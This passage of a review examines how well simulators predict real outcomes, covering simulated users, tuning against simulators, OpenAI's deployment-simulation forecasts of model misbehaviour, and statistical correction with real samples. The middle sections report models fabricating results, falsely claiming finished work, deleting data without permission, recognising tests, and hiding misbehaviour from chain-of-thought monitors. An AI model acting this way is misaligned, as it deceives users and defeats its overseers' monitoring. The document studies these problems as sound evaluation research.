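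However, the online world in this study is also simulated, and the researchers wrote the rules for how tastes change. The results show that feedback can stop offline performance from predicting online performance, but not how often this happens on real platforms. Offline and online results may also agree more closely here than they would in practice, because the initial ratings came from random pairs and so lack the bias of a real log. The eleven recommenders also include one that guesses at random and one that is given the true ratings, and such extremes tend to raise a correlation. Krauth and colleagues argue that poor performance in simulation should count as strong evidence against a recommender, and good performance as much weaker evidence for it. But a simulation with the wrong rules, like any offline filter, can also lead developers to reject a good recommender.

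A live A/B test can misjudge a feedback loop if both versions learn from the same data. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examines a test that assigned whole countries to a recommender that promoted recent content. Users in the other countries also engaged more with this content the more their viewing overlapped with that of the treated countries. The old version had apparently benefited from the new one's discoveries, so the measured difference is a poor guide to the effect of a full release. Training each version only on its own users' data removes this influence, but it leaves both with less data and may hurt one more than the other. A correct simulator could therefore look wrong when checked against such a test.

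### Versions unlike any validated before

*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that reproduces an old assistant's results exactly but can't show that a new assistant is better. The old assistant recommends one of two products at random. Users buy 80% of the time when it recommends the first and 20% when it recommends the second, so half of the logged conversations end in a purchase. The developers label each conversation with its outcome and train a simulator to act as a user whose conversation ends in a given outcome.

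To test a new assistant, the simulation draws labels in the same proportions as in the log, so half of the simulated users will buy regardless of what the assistant does. If the new assistant always recommends the first product, real users would buy 80% of the time, but the simulated rate would stay at 50%.

Tennenholtz and colleagues propose describing simulated users only by traits that they had before the conversation, such as patience, or updating each user's mood and goals from the conversation so far. A further option is to give the simulator the new assistant's instructions. They trained simulators on conversations about buying shoes with nine assistants, then tested them with four others. The table shows how often users expressed negative feelings with two of these four:

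| Users | Academic, wordy assistant | Very terse assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 13.4% | 11.9% |
| Standard simulator | 18.0% | 26.8% |
| Simulator that updates the user's state | 14.5% | 18.2% |
| As above, and given the assistant's instructions | 13.6% | 12.2% |

Real people were slightly less negative with the terse assistant than with the wordy one, but the standard simulator made the terse one look much worse. Only the last simulator ranked the two correctly. The real difference is 1.5 points and could be due to chance, but the standard simulator's error with the terse assistant is far too large to ignore. Giving the simulator the instructions works only if the team has them or can write a good summary of how the assistant behaves.

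Replayed sessions have a similar weakness, because a user's recorded messages may make no sense if a new system acts differently from the recorded one. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) tested simulated users on 89 recorded sessions with coding agents, which are language models that write and edit software. They told one agent to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and another to avoid them. A useful simulator should give the second agent better results, measured by both the work completed and the number of messages the user had to send.

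One simulator followed a script of the user's original messages. Another, designed by Kim and colleagues, used a list of what the user had wanted and the conditions under which each request arose. Their replies resembled the real ones about equally well, scoring 51 and 53 out of 100. But with the second simulator, the careful agent won 66% of comparisons, while with the scripted one it won only 56%, which is not clearly better than chance. When the new agent departed from the recorded conversation, the script often had no suitable message. In 96% of replays, the scripted user at some point just accepted the work or told the agent to carry on. This was an easy test, because the two agents were deliberately made to differ in an obvious way.

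### Tuning a system against its simulator

Tuning can turn a familiar system into one that the old validation no longer covers. In this invented example, simulated customers always prefer longer replies from a support chatbot, while real customers like more detail only up to a point:

| Typical reply | Simulated satisfaction | Real satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 60 | 60 |
| 100 words | 66 | 65 |
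| 150 words | 71 | 68 |
| 300 words | 82 | 62 |
| 600 words | 90 | 50 |

Suppose the team validates the simulator on the first three versions and finds that it ranks them correctly, with errors of at most 3 points. If the team then tunes the chatbot to raise the simulated score, it ends up with 600-word replies, the worst of the five versions. The winner's curse is usually milder, because choosing the best of a fixed set of candidates can only pick up errors that are already there, while tuning can keep changing the candidate toward whatever the simulator overrates.

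The same thing can happen when developers train an assistant by rewarding it for successful conversations. In an example from *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026), a simulated user approves an edit that a real person would reject. The assistant receives a reward for the edit, so training makes such edits more likely.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, checked the outcome of such training with real people. They trained copies of one small language model, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model told to role-play a person, and another was the same model trained further on messages real people had sent to chatbots. Language models scored the resulting conversations out of 100. In a separate study, 283 participants worked on writing tasks with two assistants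 side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

| Test | Original assistant | Trained with role-played user | Trained with user based on real messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with role-played user | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Score with user based on real messages | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Score with user based on other real messages | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| How often people preferred it to the original | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

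Training with the role-played user raised the assistant's score by 20 points in the same simulation, but people did not clearly prefer the trained assistant to the original (the 95% interval is 46.5% to 54.9%). The two trained assistants also scored almost the same with the role-played user, although people preferred the one in the last column 57.3% of the time.

A team can check its results with a second simulator that it didn't use for tuning. The simulator in the third row came from conversations with different chatbots in a different period, and the apparent gain measured with it was 12 points instead of 20. The drop is a useful warning, but 12 points would still look like a large improvement. Some of the false gain may come from the scoring, since the same language models judged the conversations in training and in these tests. The assistant could have learned what those judges score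 highly as well as what works on the simulated user.

*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu et al., 2026) shows how agreement between two simulated customers can disappear during training. A customer-service agent was trained with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer, set to give very predictable replies. On retail tasks with GPT-4.1 as the customer, the agent improved until about step 600 or 700, then got sharply worse. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, its score stayed high throughout. Comparing the two simulators only early in training would therefore have missed the later disagreement. More varied customer replies during training prevented the decline. The study used GPT-4.1 as the reference, not real customers.

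Training an agent with a simulator doesn't always give it a clear advantage with that simulator. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) compared two agents, each trained with a different simulated customer. After four passes through the training data, each agent did better with the customer it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 percentage points. After eight passes, this pattern was gone. With 34 tasks and one training run per agent, the differences were within the noise, so the experiment is too small to show whether the agents had exploited their simulators.

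A team that tunes against a simulator should therefore keep a separate record for tuned candidates. It can't use old comparisons for this record, because they cover versions that weren't tuned against the simulator.

### When to validate again

Before using a simulator in a new market, a team can test it in another market that wasn't used to develop it. *AlignUSER* (2026) evaluates a simulator on 55 past A/B tests from a food platform. On the shopping platform studied by Zhao and colleagues, the same simulator reproduced only 2% of the live effect. The change of market may explain this, but the second study also used a different outcome, compared only one pair of versions and was run by another team. Even a clear success in a second market would be weak evidence that the simulator works in a third with different customers.

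Setting an expiry date stops a team from relying on very old results, but it also throws away evidence. Suppose a team completes one deployed comparison a month and its simulator is right five times out of six. Three years of results give 30 correct out of 36, with a 95% interval of 68% to 92%. If the team counts only the last year, it has 10 out of 12, and the interval widens to 55% to 95%. An expiry date also can't protect against a sudden change the week after validation.

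Detecting a decline in the simulator's accuracy is also slow. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the team needs about 29 new comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At one comparison a month, that takes more than two years. The team should therefore decide in advance which events will trigger a new validation, such as entering another country, replacing the model behind a chatbot or starting to tune against the simulator.

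The amount of new evidence needed to revalidate a simulator depends on what has changed. If the team replaces the language model that plays its simulated users, it can rerun the simulator on its archive of past tests without any new live traffic, although the newer model may have been trained on some of the results. If the users or the product have changed, the archive no longer matches current conditions. For example, old prompts and imperfect copies of a chatbot's tools can both cause errors in replayed conversations. The team then needs new live results, and even five correct predictions out of five would leave an interval of 57% to 100% for the simulator's accuracy.

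## Forecasts of language-model misbehaviour checked after release

In June 2026, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI published deployment simulation, a method that replays conversations to forecast how often a new chatbot will do harm, for example by encouraging self-harm or claiming to have finished work that it hasn't done. They compared the method's forecasts with what happened after three new models went live in ChatGPT.

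### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Draw conversations at random from the old model's traffic, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking, and add them to the list.
4. Have a language model label every reply for each kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
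5. After release, run the same labelling on the new model's real traffic and compare the rates.

The simulation covers one reply per conversation, so it can't show how users would respond to the new model. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data, and the team left out business customers and chats with attached files. The team tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or conversations, such as hateful replies, and most of the other nine concern deception, such as inventing search results.

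The forecasts predict the rate of misbehaviour measured by a labelling model, which may differ from the true rate. If the labelling model misses half of all hateful replies in both the simulation and live traffic, a forecast can match the live result and still be half the true rate.

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) compares the simulation with a test OpenAI already used, a set of difficult prompts from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. These prompts cover nine of the 20 categories. When a category's live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Over all 20 categories and three releases, the simulation's forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the live rates on a log scale, where being off by a factor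 of two counts the same whether the rate is low or high. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

### Which categories rose and which fell

The score of 12 out of 13 covers only large live changes. Including the smaller ones gives 27 cases, from nine categories at each of three releases:

| New model | Simulation right | Difficult prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
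| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

The simulation and the difficult prompts tie on GPT-5.4, the only release for which the team finalised its forecasts before seeing the live results. Over all 27 cases, the simulation alone was right in six and the difficult prompts alone were right in two. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about 14% of the time, and more often if cases from the same release tend to favour the same method.

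Three of the simulation's six wins concern extremism. None of the models failed any of the difficult prompts on that subject, so the prompts predicted no change each time, which the study counts as wrong. This is a weakness of the prompts, since a test that every model passes can't predict a rise. But the simulation's success on extremism depends on very few replies. It predicted a rise for GPT-5.4 because the simulated rate went from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000. With about 200,000 simulated replies per model, and the half case that the study adds to every count, those rates correspond to one flagged reply and two. Without extremism, the score is 17 to 16 out of 24.

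The difficult prompts are also a weak standard for the 13 large changes. Eight of these were increases, so always predicting an increase would have given the right direction for one more change than the difficult prompts did.

Counting all 27 cases penalises both methods for missing the direction of some live changes that were too small to measure. Graphic violence went from 11.3 to 11.4 per 100,000 between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, or about 23 instances in each sample, so the direction was due to chance. A fairer test selects cases by the size of the predicted change. The simulation predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 cases and got the direction right in ten. This supports some trust in large predicted changes, although both misses came from the same release.

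The simulation predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time, but this figure covers only large changes. The key points in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* give the figure without that condition.

### Forecasts compared with the previous model's rates

To predict whether a rate would rise or fall, the team compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so errors that affected both equally cancelled out. These errors do not cancel in a forecast of the rate itself. For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the live rates were 56.0 and 63.4.

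The uninformed baseline for rates is that nothing changes, so the new model misbehaves as often as the one it replaces. The published figures for GPT-5.4 give this comparison over the 20 categories:

| | Simulation | Previous model's live rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with live rates (log scale) | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Median error | factor of 1.5 | factor of 1.5 |
| Largest error | factor of 21 | factor of 5 |
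| Categories in which it was closer | 11 | 9 |

Most of the high correlation comes from differences between categories, as with the shop's five departments. The simulation's largest error was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. Without that category, the correlation is 0.95 for the simulation and 0.88 for the old rates.

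The correlation between predicted and actual changes from the old model's rates is 0.39, or 0.73 without calculator hacking. Both figures are somewhat too high because both changes are calculated from the same measured rate for the old model, and noise in that rate shifts them in the same direction.

Before looking at the live data, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the old rates. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the live result. If a forecast gives a kind of misbehaviour probability $p$, and the labelling model flags $K$ of $N$ live replies, the score is

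$$-\frac{K\ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)}{N}$$

and lower is better. They then took the difference between the two methods' scores in each category and reversed the signs of these differences in every possible combination. If the methods were equally good, the actual average difference should look ordinary among these combinations. It did (p = 0.66), and the simulation's average score was in fact slightly worse.

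Common categories affect this average most. The simulation's largest gain, on lies about tools, almost cancelled its largest loss, on fabricated facts, and most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was closer to the live rate than the old rate was in eight of the 11 categories whose live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But choosing those categories leaves out the ones where a forecast of no change does best. Among the eight categories where the simulation predicted a change that large, it was closer than the old rate in four.

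### What the team fixed in advance

An outcome-blinded forecast is one that its authors fix before they see the result. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 went through three versions, and the table shows the p-value for each comparison:

| Version | Against the old rates | Against the difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after changes to the simulation | 0.20 | 0.006 |
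| Final, with errors corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The team registered the April forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but a day before any member looked at the live results, so the forecasts were blind to the outcomes. Only the March forecasts could have informed the decision to release the model, and they didn't clearly beat either alternative.

After seeing the results, the team found two mistakes in the registered baselines. One was in the calculation for the difficult prompts. The other gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had made the simulation look better by comparison. The team corrected them and says that the final result against the difficult prompts should not count as confirmatory.

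The difficult-prompt baseline in that comparison was also fairly easy to beat. The team converted scores on those prompts into predicted live rates by fitting a line for each category to only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted a live rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4.

### Why the calculator-hacking forecast failed

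The 21-fold miss on calculator hacking could have arisen because people asked GPT-5.4 different things than they had asked GPT-5.2, or because the simulation didn't reproduce the conditions in which the live model worked. After the release, the team could separate the two by also simulating GPT-5.4 on its own conversations:

$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{live rate}} = \frac{\text{simulated rate, old prompts}}{\text{simulated rate, new prompts}} \times \frac{\text{simulated rate, new prompts}}{\text{live rate}}$$

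The first fraction measures the shift in prompts, and the second measures the fidelity of the simulated environment. The errors from these two sources can partly cancel. With a perfectly simulated environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for at least a factor of eight in the error of the calculator-hacking forecast.

Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the system serving real users, a fault they say they have fixed. OpenAI considers this good news because it expects engineering faults to be easier to fix than errors caused by changes in what people ask. That seems reasonable for successive models that people use in much the same way. But a model with new abilities could attract new requests, and the team warns that its results are not evidence about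 such a jump in ability.

Misbehaviour rates also change while a model is in use. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. OpenAI's updates to its models' instructions may explain part of the weekly variation. The team suggests drawing prompts from the most recent weeks, which should reduce the shift, although it drew its own from a longer period.

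### Public conversations instead of private logs

Outsiders don't have access to ChatGPT's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to the release of their anonymised chats. The team had each new model write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

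Forecasts using WildChat prompts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private conversations. They also identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, which is more than chance would explain. The old prompts therefore still carried some information, which fits the finding that a shift in prompts was the smaller source of error. But WildChat's users were talking to OpenAI's models, so it may work less well for other companies' chatbots.

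The team's labelling of deceptive behaviour relies on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before replying. Outside auditors usually can't read this reasoning. Removing it raised the average error in the deception categories from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference small enough to be chance.

### How rare a problem the method can detect

The team also predicted that GPT-5.4's live traffic would contain no new kind of misbehaviour above a certain rate. It assumed that its audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least 10 times in the 700,000 conversations, and that there would be no more than ten new kinds. To have a 95% chance of catching them all, the team could allow each one only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. That requires an expected count of about 20, so the detection limit is

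$$\frac{20}{700{,}000} \approx 2.9 \text{ per } 100{,}000$$

The audit found nothing new, as predicted. But misbehaviour at a rate just below this limit would still occur more than 28,000 times among a billion daily replies.

The limit applies to the audit of live traffic after release. By the same rule, an audit of 200,000 simulated replies would have a limit of about 10 per 100,000. According to OpenAI's summary of the research, the simulation can measure much lower rates, down to 1 in 200,000 messages (0.5 per 100,000). At that rate, a simulation of 200,000 replies would have a 37% chance of containing no examples.

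The assumption that the audit detects everything that appears 10 times also has little support. The only evidence is one case, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The team later ran the audit on a simulation of that model and found the behaviour, so the audit would have detected it before release. Calculator hacking was fairly common, and a rarer or subtler fault might be harder to detect.

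If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million will miss it about 90% of the time. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the rates, on the same principle as importance weighting. This would still miss a failure that depends on a new ability if no user in the old conversations had asked for anything that required it.

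### Whether the model can tell it is in a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can undermine a safety evaluation because the model may then behave better than it would with real users. Deployment simulation should reduce this problem because its prompts come from real people.

To measure this, the team gave conversations with GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. The team also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how its overseers would judge it.

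| Measure | Real traffic | Simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy calls it an evaluation | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Model remarks on an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The copy often recognised conventional tests from their format, such as exam-style questions. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

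The simulation is much closer to real use than the conventional tests are, but the match isn't exact. Remarks about alignment tests appeared about 54 times in 299,000 real conversations and 21 times in 300,000 simulated ones, a gap too large to be chance. In an online discussion of the paper by Williams and colleagues, one commenter suggests that models become suspicious when tools return errors, and that this explains why they voiced less awareness in the simulation. If so, the low rate partly reflects a lack of realism.

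### Coding agents with simulated tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model acts as an agent. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands, and the result of each depends on files and services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the real systems could cause the damage that the simulation is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the results of these commands. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. To make the results realistic, they gave the simulating model access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only versions of network services.

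A judging model then compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids, and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the team had improved the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, while also strengthening the judge, so a different judge might find differences that this one missed.

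The team also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own sessions and found rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones. This is better evidence than the judge's choices, but it tests how well the simulation reproduces a known model, so a forecast for a new model could still fail.

OpenAI has since used the method for several coding models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, forecast slightly more misbehaviour than with GPT-5.4, nearly all of it minor. For the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast an increase in severe cases, such as deleting data from cloud storage without permission. Monitoring of employees' real use showed an increase of similar size. The forecast succeeded on an important question, but this is one comparison, and the card doesn't give the rate observed in real use.

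OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) forecast a fall in severe cases. On 54,218 simulated tasks, the monitoring model flagged GPT-6 Astra 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, 73 times. The 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 30% to 70%, so sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

Evaluation awareness is a more serious concern. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. The original sessions came from several models that may be less prone to such suspicion than Astra, which could explain part of the gap. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol.

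That check can't remove suspicions that a model doesn't write down. The same card reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, which the monitor uses to identify misbehaviour. Some of the fall in flags could therefore reflect misbehaviour becoming harder to see. Only live monitoring that doesn't rely on the chain of thought could settle this.

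Outside observers have raised similar doubts about Astra's other tests. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that examined the model before release, found stated awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of its samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. The news outlet Transformer also reported concern that Astra might be behaving well to pass the tests.

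### Forecasts published before release

OpenAI's system cards also contain forecasts for ChatGPT. In the GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, OpenAI predicted a rate for each category and warned that the estimates sometimes had "significant biases". Publishing the predictions with the model is a stronger safeguard than the one used for GPT-5.4, because readers would notice if anyone revised them after the release.

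The GPT-5.6 card, published in July, was the first chance to check these forecasts, but OpenAI reports that it had changed its simulation too much for a fair comparison with GPT-5.5's live rates. In April, OpenAI predicted 56 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5, and in July it predicted 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The July card reports no significant difference in harassment between the two models, so most of the drop probably comes from the way OpenAI measured it.

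OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on the model's own conversations and compared the simulated rates of misbehaviour with the rates in deployment. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for deception and similar behaviour. This tests only how closely the simulated environment matches the real one, because neither the prompts nor the model changed.

The July card also made new predictions for GPT-5.6 Sol, including 40% more sexual content that breaks OpenAI's rules and about 30% fewer false claims of completed work. It tests changes for significance at the 10% level without correcting for the number of categories. With 20 categories, about two would show a significant change by chance even if the models behaved identically.

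OpenAI said it would make such checks a priority in later cards. To do this, it needs to keep using the old simulation and labelling instructions until it has the live results, even after it has built better ones. The alignment section of the Astra card, published two months later, includes simulations only of employees' coding sessions and doesn't show how the ChatGPT forecasts for GPT-5.6 turned out.

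## Correcting a simulation with a small sample of real outcomes

A team can still use a biased simulator if it simulates many cases, observes the real outcome in a few of them, and uses those few to estimate the bias and remove it. Survey statisticians have long used this idea. In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues extended it to predictions from any machine-learning system.

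### How the correction works

Let $f$ be the simulated outcome of a case and $Y$ the real one. A team has $N$ cases with only a simulated outcome and $n$ paired cases with both. The prediction-powered estimate of the real average is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

The first term is the simulated average, and the second is the average gap between reality and simulation in the paired cases.

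Suppose a company sends 200 randomly chosen customer requests to a new chatbot and the rest to the old one. It then simulates how the new chatbot would have handled 10,000 of the other requests, and resolves 70% of them in simulation. It also simulates the same 200 requests that real customers brought to the new chatbot:

| | Resolved in simulation | Not resolved in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved in reality | 108 | 8 |
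| Not resolved in reality | 28 | 56 |

The chatbot actually resolved 58% of the 200 requests, compared with 68% in simulation. The correction is therefore −10 points, which lowers the estimate for all requests from 70% to 60%. This is 2 points higher than the estimate from the real cases alone because, judging by the simulation, the 200 requests were slightly harder than the rest.

The estimate is right on average even if the simulator is poor. Both groups of requests are random samples from the same traffic, so their simulated averages have the same expected value and cancel, leaving the real average. A simulator that predicted success every time would give 100% for the first term and −42 points for the second, which add up to the 58% observed in reality.

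A poor simulator can still add noise. The standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{Y-f}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{Y-f}$ is the variance of the gaps and $\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of the simulated outcomes. In the example it is 3.0 points, compared with 3.5 for the 200 real cases alone. If the simulator had flipped a coin for every request, it would have been 5.0.

### What a better simulator saves

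Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, reduce this problem by giving the simulation a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{Y}_n + \lambda\left(\bar{f}_N - \bar{f}_n\right)$$

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. When $N$ is much larger than $n$, the best weight is the covariance of $Y$ and $f$ divided by the variance of $f$. The variance of the estimate is then

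$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1-\rho^2\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the real and simulated outcomes of individual cases. Without a simulator the variance would be $\sigma_Y^2/n$, so each real case is worth $1/(1-\rho^2)$ ordinary ones.

| Case-level correlation | Variance remaining | Value of each real case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96% | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 2.0 |
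| 0.8 | 36% | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 5.3 |

The chatbot example has a correlation of 0.63, so each real request is worth about 1.7 real requests without simulation. These values assume many more simulated cases than real ones. At a correlation of 0.8, each real case would be worth 1.5 if the team had only as many simulated cases as real ones, and 2.4 if it had ten times as many. More simulation can't raise the value above 2.8.

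A simulator that ranks systems well may correlate only weakly with real outcomes on individual cases. In the tutoring study by Dou and colleagues, simulated and human ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 across the nine assistants but only 0.40 across single conversations. At 0.40, a real conversation combined with simulated results gives about as much precision as 1.2 real conversations alone. The gain could be smaller when evaluating one assistant, since some of the 0.40 comes from differences between assistants.

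Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues report similarly uneven reductions in the amount of real data needed when machine-learning predictions are corrected. Showing that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 human-labelled images with the correction and 449 without it. A test about gene activity in yeast needed 764 measurements instead of 900.

The same principle can reduce the traffic an A/B test needs. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and Feller, 2026) recommends adding each person's predicted outcome to the ordinary regression used to analyse the test. If the predictions are uninformative, the result reverts to the plain difference between the two groups.

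The gain may be tiny when the outcome is rare. Suppose half of a shop's visitors have a 1% chance of buying and the other half have a 7% chance. Even a simulator that predicted every visitor's exact chance would correlate at only 0.15 with actual purchases, and would reduce the number of visitors required by about 2%.

### Choosing the weight from few real cases

*Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) sets two goals for such a method. It should need fewer people when the predictions are good, and it should do about as well as a method without predictions when the predictions are bad. The weighted correction can miss the second goal when real cases are scarce, because the team has to estimate the best weight from those same cases.

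Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated the cost of this. For normally distributed data and unlimited simulation, the weighted correction beats the real cases alone only if

$$|\rho| > \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}$$

With 10 real cases, the correlation between simulated and real outcomes must exceed 0.35 for the correction to give a more precise estimate than the real cases alone. With 50, it must exceed 0.14. A team with 10 cases can't estimate the correlation well enough to know whether it exceeds 0.35.

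Using the same cases to choose the weight and to calculate the estimate can also make the confidence interval too narrow. A team could split the real cases in half and use each half to set the weight for the other, although this raises the required correlation (from 0.14 to 0.21 with 50 cases). It could also fix the weight in advance, perhaps from an earlier release, since the estimate is right on average for any fixed weight.

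### Robot trials

Robot developers have very few real cases because somebody has to set up each trial by hand. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) used a method called SureSim to test the correction on a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them on a plate or in a box.

They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. Each estimate used 60 paired cases and up to 700 or 2,100 additional simulated objects. A trial scored between 0 for failing to grasp the object and 1 for complete success. They tested a control program trained only to move a tomato, and a more general one called π0:

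| Program and conditions | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of gaps | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato program, new objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

The savings are the reduction in real trials needed for an equally narrow 90% interval. The standard formula predicts a saving of roughly 40% in the first row. SureSim probably saves less because its intervals are guaranteed to be valid even for small samples. That guarantee has to allow for extreme values, and gaps can range from −1 to 1, which is twice as wide as the 0 to 1 range of scores.

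The last two rows used the same program and simulator. Removing the hardest starting position left π0 with an average real score of 0.98, and the simulator couldn't predict the few remaining failures. Much of the saving with four positions therefore seems to come from the simulator distinguishing hard positions from easy ones. The team might have got some of the same benefit without a simulator by testing every position equally often.

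Additional simulations narrowed the interval only up to a point, about 500 with four positions. Badithela and colleagues also averaged 20 simulated runs, from slightly different starting points, for each real one. This removes some of the simulation's noise, which can raise the correlation without more real trials. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) recommends the same kind of averaging for simulated people, whose answers vary from one run to the next.

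### How many people a language model is worth

Prediction-powered inference requires real outcomes for the quantity a team wants to estimate. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) addresses a harder case, a new survey question that no person has answered yet. It uses old questions that both people and the model have answered to work out how much uncertainty to attach to the model's answers to the new one.

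Suppose 40% of people would answer yes to a question, but the model answers yes 60% of the time. An interval based on 10 simulated answers will usually be wide enough to include 40%, but one based on 1,000 will be too narrow to include it. Huang and colleagues therefore look for the largest number of simulated answers at which the intervals still contain the human average for enough of the old questions. After adjusting for some deliberate widening of the intervals, they interpret this number as the number of human respondents the model is equivalent to.

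The study tested eight language models, all released by 2025, on two sets of questions. On 385 questions about Americans' opinions, GPT-4o did best, and its answers were worth about as much as those of 58 people. On 412 school maths questions, the models had to predict how many pupils would answer correctly, and each model's answers were worth those of about 20 pupils or fewer.

These are small samples. A survey of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question, and a survey of 20 people has a margin of about 22 points.

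The method assumes that the new question comes from the same pool as the old ones. Its guarantee also depends on the number of old questions, $m$. If the target is 95% coverage, the guaranteed level is about

$$0.95 - \sqrt{\frac{2}{m}}$$

The opinion experiment used 231 questions for calibration, which guarantees only 86% coverage, although actual coverage was close to or above the target. If a team applied the method to A/B tests, each past test would take the place of a question, and 50 past tests would guarantee 75% coverage.

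The guarantee also holds only on average across questions. A model could be reliable on most subjects but badly wrong on one, and the interval for a question on that subject would not show the problem.

### Which real cases will do

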